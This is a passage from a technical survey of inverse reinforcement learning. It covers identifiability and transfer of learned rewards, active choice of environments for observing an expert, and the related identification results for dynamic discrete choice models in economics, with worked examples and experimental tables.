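*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* improves the dependence on ε̂. It considers a single expert, a fixed number of steps, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Earlier analyses showed that the expert's excess loss under the learned reward falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The new proof gives 1/n, so halving the loss takes only twice as many demonstrations. It also removes the common assumption that the expert visits every part of the state space often enough. The paper also proves that no method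 can estimate the weights at a rate better than 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, when the environment is deterministic and the true reward is in the assumed class.

The faster rate does not by itself solve the transfer problem. The error in the weights also falls as 1/n, but the proof measures that error by how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to each change in the weights. A change that barely affects behaviour adds almost nothing to this measure, so the learned reward can still be far from the true one in that direction. Reversing the sign of the reward in the weak-influence environment is one such change.

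More data also cannot correct a wrong model of the expert. In the paper on transferability, a small departure by each expert from the assumed behaviour adds 2K times its size to ε̂, and the narrow angle magnifies the sum. Errors in the transition laws matter in the same way, so an observer who estimates these laws by counting cannot trust an angle smaller than the estimation error.

### Learning from two winds

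Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the role of the angle on a 6 × 6 grid with four moves. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. With probability β, the wind pushed the agent one step further in the wind's direction. Unlike in Rolland and colleagues' windy gridworld, the wind direction was fixed within each environment, so it was not part of the state. They set β to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and gave the learner between 1,000 and 1,000,000 runs of 100 steps from each expert. They drew ten true rewards at random, each assigning 1 or −1 to ten square-move pairs.

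They then used the learned rewards in two target environments. One had a strong south wind. The other had no wind, but the command for right moved the agent down, down moved it left, left moved it up, and up moved it right.

Stronger winds gave a larger second principal angle, a learned reward closer to the true one, and a smaller loss in both target environments. The effect was greater in the target with shifted controls. This is plausible, because a reward that merely favours the expert's usual command in each square has the same weakness as the lever reward. When the angle was small, the learned reward depended heavily on the algorithm's random initial values, so the data did not determine the reward.

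The method also needed a lot of data in this experiment. The learned rewards kept improving as the number of runs grew to a million per expert, or 100 million decisions on a grid of 36 squares. The researchers attribute this to overfitting and suggest restricting the reward to a few features. They tested the method only on a small simulated grid, with rewards of a kind that few real tasks have.

### Solving the source and target together

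An observer often knows the target environment in advance and can collect data there, even if no expert has acted in it. For example, a hospital might have records of experienced doctors treating one group of patients, and ordinary records from another group who respond differently to the same drugs. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with one source and one target, which may differ in transition law, discount factor and temperature. The target data show what happened after each action but contain no rewards, and the actions need not have been good.

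The obvious approach is to estimate the reward first and then treat it as known while solving the target. Both steps solve equations like the one for Q in the first section. With limited data and imperfect optimisation, the fitted values don't satisfy the source equation exactly, and the amount by which they miss is called the residual. With this approach, any error behind that residual passes directly into the target's reward and causes a proportional error in the target's values.

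The alternative is to fit the source and target equations as one problem. This helps because the residual of an imperfect fit contains the information needed to correct its error. Suppose q should satisfy q = 1 + 0.9q, so that its true value is 10, but the fit gives 9.5. The right-hand side is then 9.55, so the residual is 0.05. Dividing the residual by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.5, the fit's exact error.

Hao and colleagues prove that, near the true solution, solving the two sets of equations jointly makes this correction automatically. In matrix form, the target equation gains a term that multiplies the source residual by the inverse of (I − γP), where P gives the transition probabilities between state-action pairs in the source. When a fitted source value is slightly wrong, the resulting changes in the target's reward and in the added term cancel to first order, leaving only effects proportional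 to products of small errors.

Two other first-order errors remain under both approaches, because the observer must estimate the source and target transition laws from data. If the first step of the reward-first approach satisfied its estimated equation exactly, that step would leave no error to correct. Hao and colleagues also warn that the joint approach may not be more accurate in every finite sample, since it solves a larger problem. Its guarantee requires the source data to cover the situations that the best target policy reaches, and the main analysis takes the expert's policy as known. Estimating that policy adds an error, for which they derive a separate correction.

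Their guarantees improve slowly with the sample size n. The bound on the squared error in the target's values falls as 1/√n. The bound on the policy's suboptimality depends on the square root of that bound, so it falls only as n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much data.

### The sepsis simulator

The comparison of the two approaches used a simulator of sepsis treatment with four clinical variables and three treatments that a doctor can turn on or off, which gives 128 states and 8 actions. The target differed from the source in how patients respond, the discount factor, and the temperature. The target data contained 25,000 episodes of 20 steps each. The source data ranged from 2,500 to 12,500 episodes, since expert demonstrations are often scarcer.

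The table shows averages for the smallest source dataset, over ten random draws of the data and ten training runs on each draw. Lower is better in every column.

| Target temperature | Suboptimality, reward first | Suboptimality, joint | Squared error in state values, reward first | Squared error in state values, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.38 | 6.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.77 | 6.33 |
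| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.60 | 2.87 |

The joint approach estimated the value of each state with errors 8 to 12 times smaller. The advantage was greatest when source data were scarce, as the theory predicts. But it reduced the suboptimality of the treatment policies by only about 1% to 4%. A policy depends only on how the actions in a state compare with each other, so large errors in value can leave the choice of treatment almost unchanged. The gain in this simulator therefore matters more to someone who needs to know how well patients will do under a policy than to someone who only wants a good policy.

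A variant of the joint method shows why the learned reward should not be reused in other targets. The variant learned a correction to the reward-first solution. At a temperature of 0.05, its policy was as good as the main joint method's, with a suboptimality of 0.168, but its reward error was 18.62, compared with 4.76 for the main joint method and 5.63 for the reward-first approach. The variant had found a poor reward that happened to work in this target, and nothing in the procedure makes such a reward suitable for another target.

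### If the normalisation is wrong

With only one source, Hao and colleagues have to fix the reward by a normalisation. The observer names an anchor policy and states its average immediate reward. This generalises the previous section's condition, in which a known policy had zero expected reward in every state. In the sepsis experiment, the anchor policy is to give no treatment. Economists use the same device. Hao and colleagues say their paper concerns what happens after a normalisation is chosen, not whether the choice is right.

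A wrong choice adds potential shaping to the true reward. The potential v of a state is the total discounted error in the normalisation that the agent would accumulate by following the anchor policy from there in the source. In the target, with transition law T₂ and discount factor γ₂, the shaping produces a leftover like the one in the first section, and the reward for each state and action is off by

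Σ [γ₂T₂(s′|s, a) − γ₁T₁(s′|s, a)] v(s′)

apart from harmless shaping. The learned policy therefore favours actions that lead to states with a high v more often in the target than they did in the source.

For example, suppose a day of illness has a reward of −1, a healthy day has a reward of 0, and the side effects of treatment reduce the reward by a further 0.5. In the source, a sick patient recovers by the next day with probability 0.5 without treatment and 0.9 with it, and then stays healthy. The observer assumes that giving no treatment has a reward of 0 in every state, which is wrong for sick patients. With a discount factor of 0.9, the potential of being sick is 1 / (1 − 0.45) = 1.82. The learned reward for treating a sick patient is −1.5 + 1.82 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.82 = 0.15, so treatment seems slightly pleasant in itself.

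In the target environment, the infection is resistant, and treated patients recover no faster than untreated ones. At a temperature of 1, a doctor with the true reward treats with probability 0.378, while one with the learned reward treats with probability 0.539. More data or joint estimation would not correct this, because both converge to the solution determined by the normalisation. Outside evidence can help, such as separate records of how patients fare on average under standard care. The observer can then use standard care as the anchor policy and take its average reward from the records instead of assuming it.

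## Choosing the environments in which to watch the expert

In the previous section's two-state example, the second environment was so similar to the first that the expert's behaviour there added almost no information. An observer who can choose the environments can look for more informative ones. A psychologist decides where to put the walls of a mouse's maze, and a robotics lab can change an object's weight much more cheaply than it can hire a skilled operator for another demonstration.

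*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) begins with a learner that can choose any transition law for a fixed set of states and actions, and then sees the expert's whole policy. The expert is a strict maximiser, and the reward depends only on the state.

Even this learner cannot determine the reward completely, because adding a constant to such an expert's reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the expert's behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as harmless, like not knowing whether somebody counts in dollars or cents. They call the rest of the uncertainty experimental unidentifiability and prove that a small number of well-chosen environments removes it.

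The learner first looks for the state with the highest reward. It divides the candidate states into pairs and builds an environment in which the expert can either stay in its current state or move to the other state of the pair. The expert's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One environment can include all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The learner finds the state with the lowest reward in the same way.

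In every remaining state, the learner then gives the expert two actions. One keeps the expert where it is. The other is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise, and the expert can never leave either. An expert who prefers to stay must value its state more than the gamble. By adjusting α in each new environment, the learner narrows down the α at which the expert is indifferent, which gives the state's reward relative to the best and the worst. With 100 states, the learner needs seven environments to find the best state, seven more to find the worst, and another six to estimate every other reward to within 1% of the range between the best and worst rewards. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the accuracy required.

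A real maze cannot be changed so that one step takes a mouse to any square, so a learner may have only a limited list of environments to choose from. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. Each time, the learner picks the environment that is sure to rule out the largest share of the rewards that still fit the expert's behaviour, whatever the expert does there. This rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as much.

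The greedy rule was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which the learner could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. After the learner had seen the expert's policy in 25 mazes, its largest error on any square was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random ways of placing walls. The greedy rule needed only 16 mazes to reach 0.97. With a single maze, even the lowest error was above 5.

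### When somebody else sets the tasks

A household robot or a self-driving car usually cannot choose its tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner who acts for the same person in one task after another. In their model, one part of the reward is specific to the task and known to the learner, such as a reward for parking the car. The other part is unknown and the same in every task, such as the person's dislike of boxing in the neighbours' cars.

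If the learner can set the tasks, it can use the known part of the reward to measure the unknown part. In every state, the expert can stay or leave for a reference state whose reward is zero. The learner adds a known amount to the reward for staying and watches whether the expert stays. If all the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven rounds of adjusting these amounts determine each one to within 0.01, however many states there are, because the learner tests all the states at once. Since the added amounts are known, the learner also recovers the scale of the reward, which Amin and Singh's learner could not.

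The harder case is one in which an adversary sets the tasks. In each round:

1. The adversary chooses an environment and a task reward, and the learner sees both.
2. The learner proposes a policy.
3. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε under the person's true reward, this counts as a mistake, and the person shows the learner the best behaviour.

Amin and colleagues prove that an algorithm exists that makes at most

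2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, where d is the number of unknown rewards, one fewer than the number of states. The number of tasks does not appear in the bound, so it holds even if the tasks never end.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that contains the true reward, and acts as if the reward at the centre were the true one. When it makes a mistake, the person's behaviour is better than the learner's under the true reward but no better under the central one. The learner can therefore make a flat cut through the centre, keep the side where the person's behaviour is better, and enclose that side in a new, smaller ellipsoid. A mistake counts only if the learner's behaviour is worse than the person's by more than ε under the true reward, so a cut never removes rewards that are within ε/2 of the true one in every state. This means the volume cannot shrink forever.

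With ten unknown rewards and ε = 0.01, each mistake reduces the volume by at least 4.4%, and the bound is about 1,570 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε), so some dependence on the number of states is unavoidable.

A learner can stop making mistakes without knowing the reward, for example by copying the first demonstration when the adversary sets the same task every day. The learner has identified the reward only when no possible task could lead to another mistake. Amin and colleagues also consider a learner who cannot change the environment but can choose the task rewards. This works unless some part of the reward adds the same amount to every policy, like the delivery driver's enjoyment of sunny days, which putting a price on sunny days would not reveal.

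The protocol is demanding because the person must notice every serious mistake and show a complete policy. In a more realistic version, the person shows a single run from the state where the learner went wrong, since a run from the beginning might never reach that state. The learner must then average over many such runs before each cut, and the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

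### Picking the environment where the estimate does worst

Real experts make errors, and an observer usually sees a few runs and no complete policy. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore have the learner keep a probability distribution over possible rewards and update it after each demonstration, assuming a Boltzmann-rational expert. To choose the next environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest expected loss in each one, given its current beliefs, and picks the environment where this smallest loss is greatest:

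max over T, min over π, of the average over R of [best value under R and T − value of π under R and T]

Suppose the learner knows that room A is worth 1 and room B is worth 0, and thinks that room C is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. In an environment with levers to A and B, it already knows which lever to pull, so its expected loss is zero. With levers to A and C, it has a 50% chance of losing 1 whichever lever it pulls, so its expected loss is 0.5. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration with levers to A and C. It would never ask for one in which both levers lead to C, even though it knows least about that room, because the choice of lever makes no difference there and the expected loss is zero.

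The main illustration is a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and several lava squares worth −1. The learner could add, move or remove obstacles, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze. In a fixed maze, the expert always walked to the nearest goal, so the learner never located the other two. When the learner chose the mazes, it blocked the routes to goals it had already located, and it found all three goals after three mazes. With randomly placed obstacles, it had not found all three even after eight mazes, because the expert usually still had a way to the same goal.

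For larger problems, the researchers combined the idea with AIRL, the adversarial method with a state-only reward. The learner fits one reward to all the environments and a separate shaping term to each. They gave each method 50 demonstrations and tested it in ten environments where they had not observed the expert. The table shows average scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

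| Method | Continuous maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Watching the expert in several environments clearly helped on the hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the half-cheetah, but choosing those environments carefully did no better than picking them at random. On the maze and the swimmer, the chosen environments led by 18 and 16 points. With only five runs on the maze and ten on the swimmer, those gaps are about 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors, so the evidence for choosing environments carefully is much weaker than the evidence for using several. The swimmer also shows that copying the expert can work perfectly well when the best behaviour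 barely depends on the changes between environments.

The method takes a lot of computation, because the learner must train new policies for every candidate environment, and the number of training runs grows with the square of the number of rounds. It also has no guarantee about how many demonstrations it needs.

### How much each environment adds

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee. The expert is entropy-regularised, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In each round, the learner picks one environment from a finite list and watches one or more runs of the expert there. The aim is to learn a reward whose optimal policy in each listed environment is also close to optimal under the expert's true reward.

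The rule depends on how much an environment can show about each direction in which the weights might be wrong. Take a change v in the weights, and let A(s, a) be how much more of v's reward the expert can expect over the rest of the run by taking action a in state s, compared with its average choice there. At temperature λ, the information that an environment provides about v is

I(v) = (1/λ) × expected value of (sum of A(s, a) over a run)²

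If the information in a direction is large, a small change to the reward in that direction would visibly alter the expert's behaviour. The information is zero for changes that do not affect behaviour, such as shaping or a reward for a state the expert cannot reach.

When an expert chooses once between two levers at a temperature of 1, the information about the difference in their values is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of pulling the first. This is 0.25 for an expert who pulls each lever half the time and 0.0099 for one who pulls the same lever 99% of the time. The learner would need about 25 times as many demonstrations from the second expert to estimate the difference equally well.

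Information from different rounds adds up. The gain from another environment is the largest ratio, over all directions, between the information it would provide and the information the learner already has:

gain = max over v of I(v) in that environment / total I(v) so far

Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has enough data, the learned reward's suboptimality in any environment on the list is at most that environment's gain times a factor that is the same for the whole list. The environment with the largest gain therefore has the weakest guarantee, and the learner watches the expert there next.

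The two-lever world illustrates the rule. As before, let a be the person's preference for lever L and b the preference for room A. The learner can watch the person under the original wiring, the swapped wiring, or a worn version of the original in which each lever leads to its usual room nine times out of ten. Suppose the person has the room reward, so a is 0 and b is 1.

| Environment | Log odds of pulling L | Gain after one demonstration in each | Gain after a second demonstration with swapped wiring |
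|---|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | a + 0.9b | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Worn wiring | a + 0.72b | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Swapped wiring | a − 0.9b | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The learner picks the swapped wiring first, then the original, and after that alternates between them. It never picks the worn wiring, which gives nearly the same information as the original. A learner that cycled through all three wirings would use a third of its demonstrations on the worn one. If the list contained 99 slightly worn copies and one swapped wiring, cycling would use the swapped one only once in 100 rounds.

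### The warm-up

The information depends on how the expert behaves, which in turn depends on the reward that the learner is trying to find. The algorithm therefore begins with a warm-up, in which the learner cycles through all the environments on the list until its estimate of the reward is good enough to compute the gains reliably. After that, it follows the rule.

The warm-up that the theory requires is very long. In deterministic environments with runs of ten steps, ten unknown weights, features of length at most 1 and a temperature of 1, the condition for a 95% guarantee with one demonstration per round requires about 200 million units of information in the least-known direction. Each demonstration adds at most 100, so the warm-up would take at least two million demonstrations. Villin and colleagues call the condition conservative and note that the learner cannot compute the required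 length in practice, since it depends on the unknown reward. In their experiments, they set the warm-up to a third of the budget.

If alternating between choosing an environment and watching the expert is impractical, the learner can choose all the environments in advance by computing the information for an expert who has no preferences.

### A bound with two parts

Suppose that the warm-up uses at most half of the budget. Let N be the total number of demonstrations and d the number of independent directions in the weights that the listed environments can reveal between them. When outcomes are deterministic, the suboptimality in every listed environment is then at most proportional to

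λd²/N

apart from logarithmic factors. (Random outcomes add noise, which makes the bound larger.) Halving the loss takes about twice as many demonstrations, where the earlier bound for two fixed environments needed four times as many.

The number of environments affects only the warm-up. If the learner instead keeps cycling through the environments, the same analysis replaces one factor of d with the number of environments, so with ten directions and 100 environments the guarantee is ten times worse. The learner can also watch many runs each time it changes the environment without weakening the bound, up to at least 1,000 in the warm-up example above.

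For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second part, proportional to

G × B²

B is the largest size the weights could have, and G is the most information the new environment would provide about any direction that none of the listed environments reveals. More demonstrations do not reduce this part, and only adding a suitable environment to the list would help. The two-lever world has one unrevealed direction, the value of the rooms compared with the end state.

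The full bound also multiplies both parts by a factor that can grow almost exponentially with the size of the weights and with the square of the run length when the new environment depends on unrevealed directions. The bound is therefore most useful for new environments that the list nearly covers.

### Results in small environments

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, grouped into lists of ten. They used the principal angles from the previous section to control how well rewards learned in one environment would transfer to the others. When all ten revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference, and copying did about as well as learning a reward. When all ten differed to a similar degree, the rule chose them in turn. Its advantage was greatest on arbitrarily diverse lists, where some environments were nearly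 redundant and others were unusual. There it mostly chose five environments that transferred well on average and the most isolated one.

The researchers then took the rewards learned from 100 demonstrations and used them in 1,000 environments that were not on the list. The table shows the worst suboptimality across these environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Evenly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
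|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the arbitrarily diverse list, active choice without a warm-up had a 36% lower loss than taking turns and a 24% lower loss than environment design. The version with a warm-up, which has the theoretical guarantee, did slightly worse than the version without one. Neither result tests the guarantee, because the experiments used 100 demonstrations, far fewer than it requires. Villin and colleagues suggest that the rule may not need a warm-up because it naturally starts with environments that reveal something about directions not yet covered.

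The second test used lists of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares, three goals of different value and an action for waiting. Without a warm-up, active choice achieved the same worst-case suboptimality with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The version with a warm-up needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up, partly because it took turns for the first third of its budget.

### Why unsolvable mazes helped

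The rule often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that such mazes give no information and listed them among the drawbacks of placing obstacles at random.

Both views can be right, depending on the maze. If walls enclose the expert completely, its behaviour shows almost nothing about the reward. If it can walk around but never reach a goal, an entropy-regularised expert with no reason to prefer any square moves at random, which shows that the squares it can reach are all worth the same. This evidence is strong because an undecided expert responds most to small differences in reward. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal, so its behaviour shows little about the squares it passes.

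Learning that ordinary squares have zero reward matters for transfer. Suppose the learner wrongly gives one such square a reward of 0.1. In a new maze where the goals are far away, a policy that waits on that square for 20 steps collects 2, which could be more than the expected reward from walking to a goal.

This argument depends on the model of the expert. A person in a maze with no way out would probably search for a hidden exit, then give up and stand still. A learner that assumed the person was an entropy-regularised expert would conclude that they like the square where they stopped. The experiments used simulated experts that followed the model exactly, so they do not show whether unsolvable mazes would help with human demonstrators.

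### Why one environment was worse than copying

On both kinds of list, a reward learned in one environment did worse than a policy copied from one. This seems to contradict the original argument for learning rewards, that a reward still works after changes that make a copied policy useless.

Villin and colleagues attribute the poor result for the single-environment reward to the second part of their bound, since one environment leaves many directions unrevealed. In those directions, the learned weights can be wrong by any amount the learner allows. The learned reward probably did worse than copying because a planner searches the new environment for the policy that scores best under that reward, so it favours states that the reward overvalues. A copied policy repeats the expert's old behaviour, which may suit the new environment badly but has no systematic tendency to do harm. In the previous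 section's two-state example, a policy trained on the wrong reward likewise lost far more than random behaviour.

AIRL's advantage over copying in the maze with a moved wall does not conflict with this, because that one environment was enough to identify a state-only reward. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, even cycling through ten environments barely beat copying from one (19.59 against 20.01). Having several environments helped little when most of the demonstrations came from the wrong ones.

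### What the method still needs

All the environments in these experiments are small enough for a computer to enumerate every state and find an exact solution. The learner has to compute an optimal policy for each environment on the list, which takes a lot of computation when the list is long. Villin and colleagues suggest training one policy that takes the environment as an input, but they have not tried it.

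The reward must also be a weighted sum of features that the learner knows in advance. This doesn't restrict the reward in a small environment, where each state and action can have its own feature, but in a large one somebody has to choose the features. The researchers propose taking them from the last layer of a neural network instead. The guarantee would then hold only if the true reward were a weighted sum of the features the network learned.

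As with the earlier methods, the learner must know the expert's temperature. A wrong temperature, or any other departure from the model, adds to the bounds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is under the assumed model.

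## Adding and removing actions: firm entry and farmland use

In the previous section, the expert had the same actions in every environment, but the available actions often change, as when a regulator bans a drug, a lever breaks or a shop stocks a new product. Suppose everything else stays the same, including the effects of the remaining actions, the discount factor and the expert's temperature. An observer who has watched an entropy-regularised expert in one environment can then predict what the expert will do after losing an action, but usually not after gaining one.

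### Removing an action

The rewards on states and actions that fit such an expert differ from the true one only by potential shaping. Shaping changes the reward of each state and action by an amount that does not depend on which other actions are available. If an action is removed, two rewards that fit the expert therefore still differ only by shaping on the remaining actions. Both lead to the same policy in the smaller environment, so the observer does not need to know which of them is true.

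For example, suppose room A in the two-lever world offers a choice between sitting, with a reward of 1, and reading, which has a reward of 0 like everything else. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the expert pulls L with probability 0.765 and, once in room A, sits with probability 0.731. An incorrect reward function that assigns 1.182 to pulling L, −0.313 to sitting and −1.313 to reading fits this behaviour equally well.

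If we remove the chair, the expert can only read. Under the true reward, going to room A is then worth nothing, and the expert pulls L half the time. Under the incorrect reward, pulling L is worth 1.182 − 0.9 × 1.313 = 0, so the prediction is the same. A copied policy would still pull L with probability 0.765. Under both rewards, the expert also loses the same amount of value when the chair is removed, because shaping shifts the value of each state by the same amount before and after the change.

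### Adding an action

In the original two-lever world, the expert either likes room A (the room reward) or likes pulling L (the lever reward). If someone installs a third lever, M, that also leads to room A, the lever reward gives nothing for pulling M.

| Lever | Probability, room reward | Probability, lever reward |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.416 | 0.552 |
| M | 0.416 | 0.224 |
| R | 0.169 | 0.224 |

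The expert never had the chance to pull M, so the observed behaviour gives no evidence about M's reward. Learning that M is effortless to pull would not help, because both rewards already give zero for pulling it. They differ in the value they assign to room A, which the expert's choices between L and R could not determine.

Knowing how M relates to the old levers does help. If M is a second handle on the same mechanism as L, and the expert finds the two equally pleasant to pull, then M's reward equals L's, whatever that is. Both reward functions then predict that the expert pulls L and M with probability 0.416 each.

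### Experts who always take the best action

Removing an action is safe only because an entropy-regularised expert sometimes takes its second-best action. Suppose levers L, M and R lead to rooms worth 1, 0.5 and 0. An entropy-regularised expert pulls them with probabilities 0.489, 0.312 and 0.199. If L breaks, the observer can correctly predict that the expert will pull M with probability 0.611.

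A strict maximiser always pulls L. It would do the same if the rooms behind M and R were worth 0 and 0.5, so when L breaks, the observer cannot tell which lever the maximiser will choose. Removing a lever the maximiser never pulls is harmless, since L is still the best.

At a temperature of 0.1, the entropy-regularised expert in this example pulls M about once in 91 tries and R about once in 8,200. An observer with a few dozen demonstrations would probably see neither, and so would learn little more than from a strict maximiser.

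### Harold Zurcher's buses

Economists have studied such changes for decades, because they estimate people's preferences largely to predict behaviour under new policies. They call the reward a "payoff" and a hypothetical change a "counterfactual", and they call their models of repeated choice "dynamic discrete choice models".

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, applied such a model to Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher either kept a bus's engine or replaced it, at an average cost of about $8,000. Rust had ten years of monthly records and estimated the model on 104 buses. He wanted to infer the costs Zurcher weighed, including the unrecorded loss of goodwill when a bus broke down. Rust noted that operations researchers usually started from costs and derived the best replacement schedule, while he was solving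 the "inverse" problem.

In these models, each action's payoff has a part that depends on the observed state, such as the engine's mileage, and a random shock that only the decision-maker sees. The decision-maker always chooses the best action, but the shocks make the choices look random to the economist. If the shocks follow the type I extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are those of an entropy-regularised expert with a temperature of 1. The results above therefore also apply to these models.

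Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, measured how much ambiguity about payoffs remains when an economist observes only people's choices. The economist has to assume a distribution of the shocks, a discount factor, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action. Under each set of assumptions, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the data. Magnac and Thesmar also cite Charles Manski's result that a model in which people ignore the future can explain any such data. For example, a person with the lever reward and a discount factor of zero would pull L exactly as often as someone who looks ahead to room A.

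*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) counts the equations and unknowns when the economist knows the distribution of the shocks but not the discount factor. With J states and K actions, there are 2JK equations and 2JK + J + 1 unknowns. The economist therefore needs at least J + 1 more restrictions, one for each state and one for the discount factor.

Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to operate. Economists more often set the payoff of one action to zero in every state. This is harmless if people make a single choice, because it amounts to adding the same number to the payoff of every action in a state, which does not affect the choice. In a dynamic model, however, if the true payoff of that action is not zero, this adds potential shaping to the true payoffs, as the wrong reward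 for untreated patients did in an earlier section. The resulting errors cancel out in the original setting, so the model still reproduces the observed choices, but they may not cancel after some changes to that setting.

### Predictions that do not need the payoffs

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general condition for when they do. Choose a reference action J, and write r_a for the list of payoffs of action a in every state. For every other action,

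r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − γT_a)(I − γT_J)⁻¹

Here T_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix, and b_a is a list of numbers that the economist calculates from the observed choices and transitions. The economist can choose any values for r_J, and the equation then determines the other payoffs.

The same equation must hold after a policy change, with the new payoffs, the new transition law and the new choice probabilities. Suppose the policy turns the payoffs r_a into H_a r_a + g_a, where H_a is a known matrix and g_a a list of known amounts. Substituting the old equation into the new one leaves a single term that contains the unknown r_J:

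(H_a A_a − Ã_a H_J) r_J

Ã_a is A_a recalculated for the new transition law and discount factor. The economist can predict the new behaviour without knowing the payoffs if and only if the matrix in brackets is zero for every action. This condition is easy to check because it depends only on the policy, the discount factors and the transition laws, not on the amounts g_a. A more general version covers nearly any change in payoffs, including changes that mix the payoffs of several actions.

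An observer can infer from an agent's choices the difference in total discounted payoff between always taking one action and always taking another. A prediction is safe if it needs only these differences. In the two-lever world, the observer knows that L is worth 0.9 more than R. Adding a payoff of 0.5 for pulling R reduces this advantage to 0.4 and lowers the probability of L to 0.599 under both the room reward and the lever reward. But doubling whatever the agent gains from being in room A raises the probability of L to 0.858 under the room reward and leaves it at 0.711 under the lever reward, because the lever reward gives the agent nothing for being in room A.

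The table applies the condition to common types of policy. Each row assumes that nothing else changes.

| Change | When choices alone are enough to predict the new behaviour |
|---|---|
| Add known amounts to any payoffs | Always |
| Multiply every payoff by the same positive number | Always |
| Change some payoffs by a percentage | Only with special transition laws, and only if all actions in a state change by the same percentage |
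| Remove an action | Always |
| Add an action | Only if its payoffs and transitions are the same weighted average of those of existing actions, apart from known amounts |
| Change the transition law or discount factor | Only if every A_a stays the same |
| Give one group another group's payoffs for one action | Never |
| Give one group another group's payoffs for all actions | Only if A_a is the same for both groups, as when their transition laws match |

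Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) and Norets and Tang (2014) with showing that economists can predict the effects of known additions to payoffs but generally not the effects of a new transition law. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' own contributions include the results on changes to the action set. Economists have often studied changes of this kind, such as restricting access to medical care in the first days of an illness or adding an insurance option for farmers in rural India.

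Removing an action can also remove states. For example, if a government bans large factories, no firm can have had a large factory last year. The prediction is still valid when the state consists of last period's action and variables that the agent cannot influence. The remaining actions then lead only to remaining states, so shaping their payoffs never involves the removed states.

Rust wanted to know how often Zurcher would replace engines if replacement became more expensive. If the cost rises by a known amount, the economist can predict the answer. If higher wages raise the cost by 10%, Zurcher's choices alone are not enough for a prediction, because the size of the increase depends on the original cost, which those choices do not reveal. Rust's assumptions supply a value for this cost, so the prediction depends on those assumptions being right. Accounting records can help, provided they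 cover everything Zurcher counted as a cost.

Predicting how people respond to a policy is also not enough to know how much they gain from it. For example, we can predict how doubling every payoff changes someone's choices, but a person whose payoffs were all 5 higher would make the same choices and gain much more from the doubling. When a policy instead adds known amounts to payoffs, Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the economist can calculate the gain as well as predict the choices.

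### A firm that enters and leaves a market

A simulated firm illustrates how much distortion can result from assuming a payoff of zero. In each period the firm is either active in a market or not. It pays 9 to enter and receives a scrap value of 10 for its equipment when it leaves. While it stays, it earns an operating profit of 13.5, 6 or 0.17, depending on demand, and pays a fixed cost of 5.5. The discount factor is 0.95. The economist knows the operating profits, how demand changes and exactly how often the firm makes each choice.

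Even so, one number remains free. If the potential is u in every state where the firm was active last period and 0 in every other state, shaping changes the scrap value to 10 − u, the entry cost to 9 − 0.95u and the fixed cost to 5.5 + 0.05u. The firm behaves the same for any u. Data on scrap values and fixed costs are rare, so economists usually set one of them to zero. Setting the scrap value to zero makes u 10, and setting the fixed cost to zero makes u −110.

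| | True value | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
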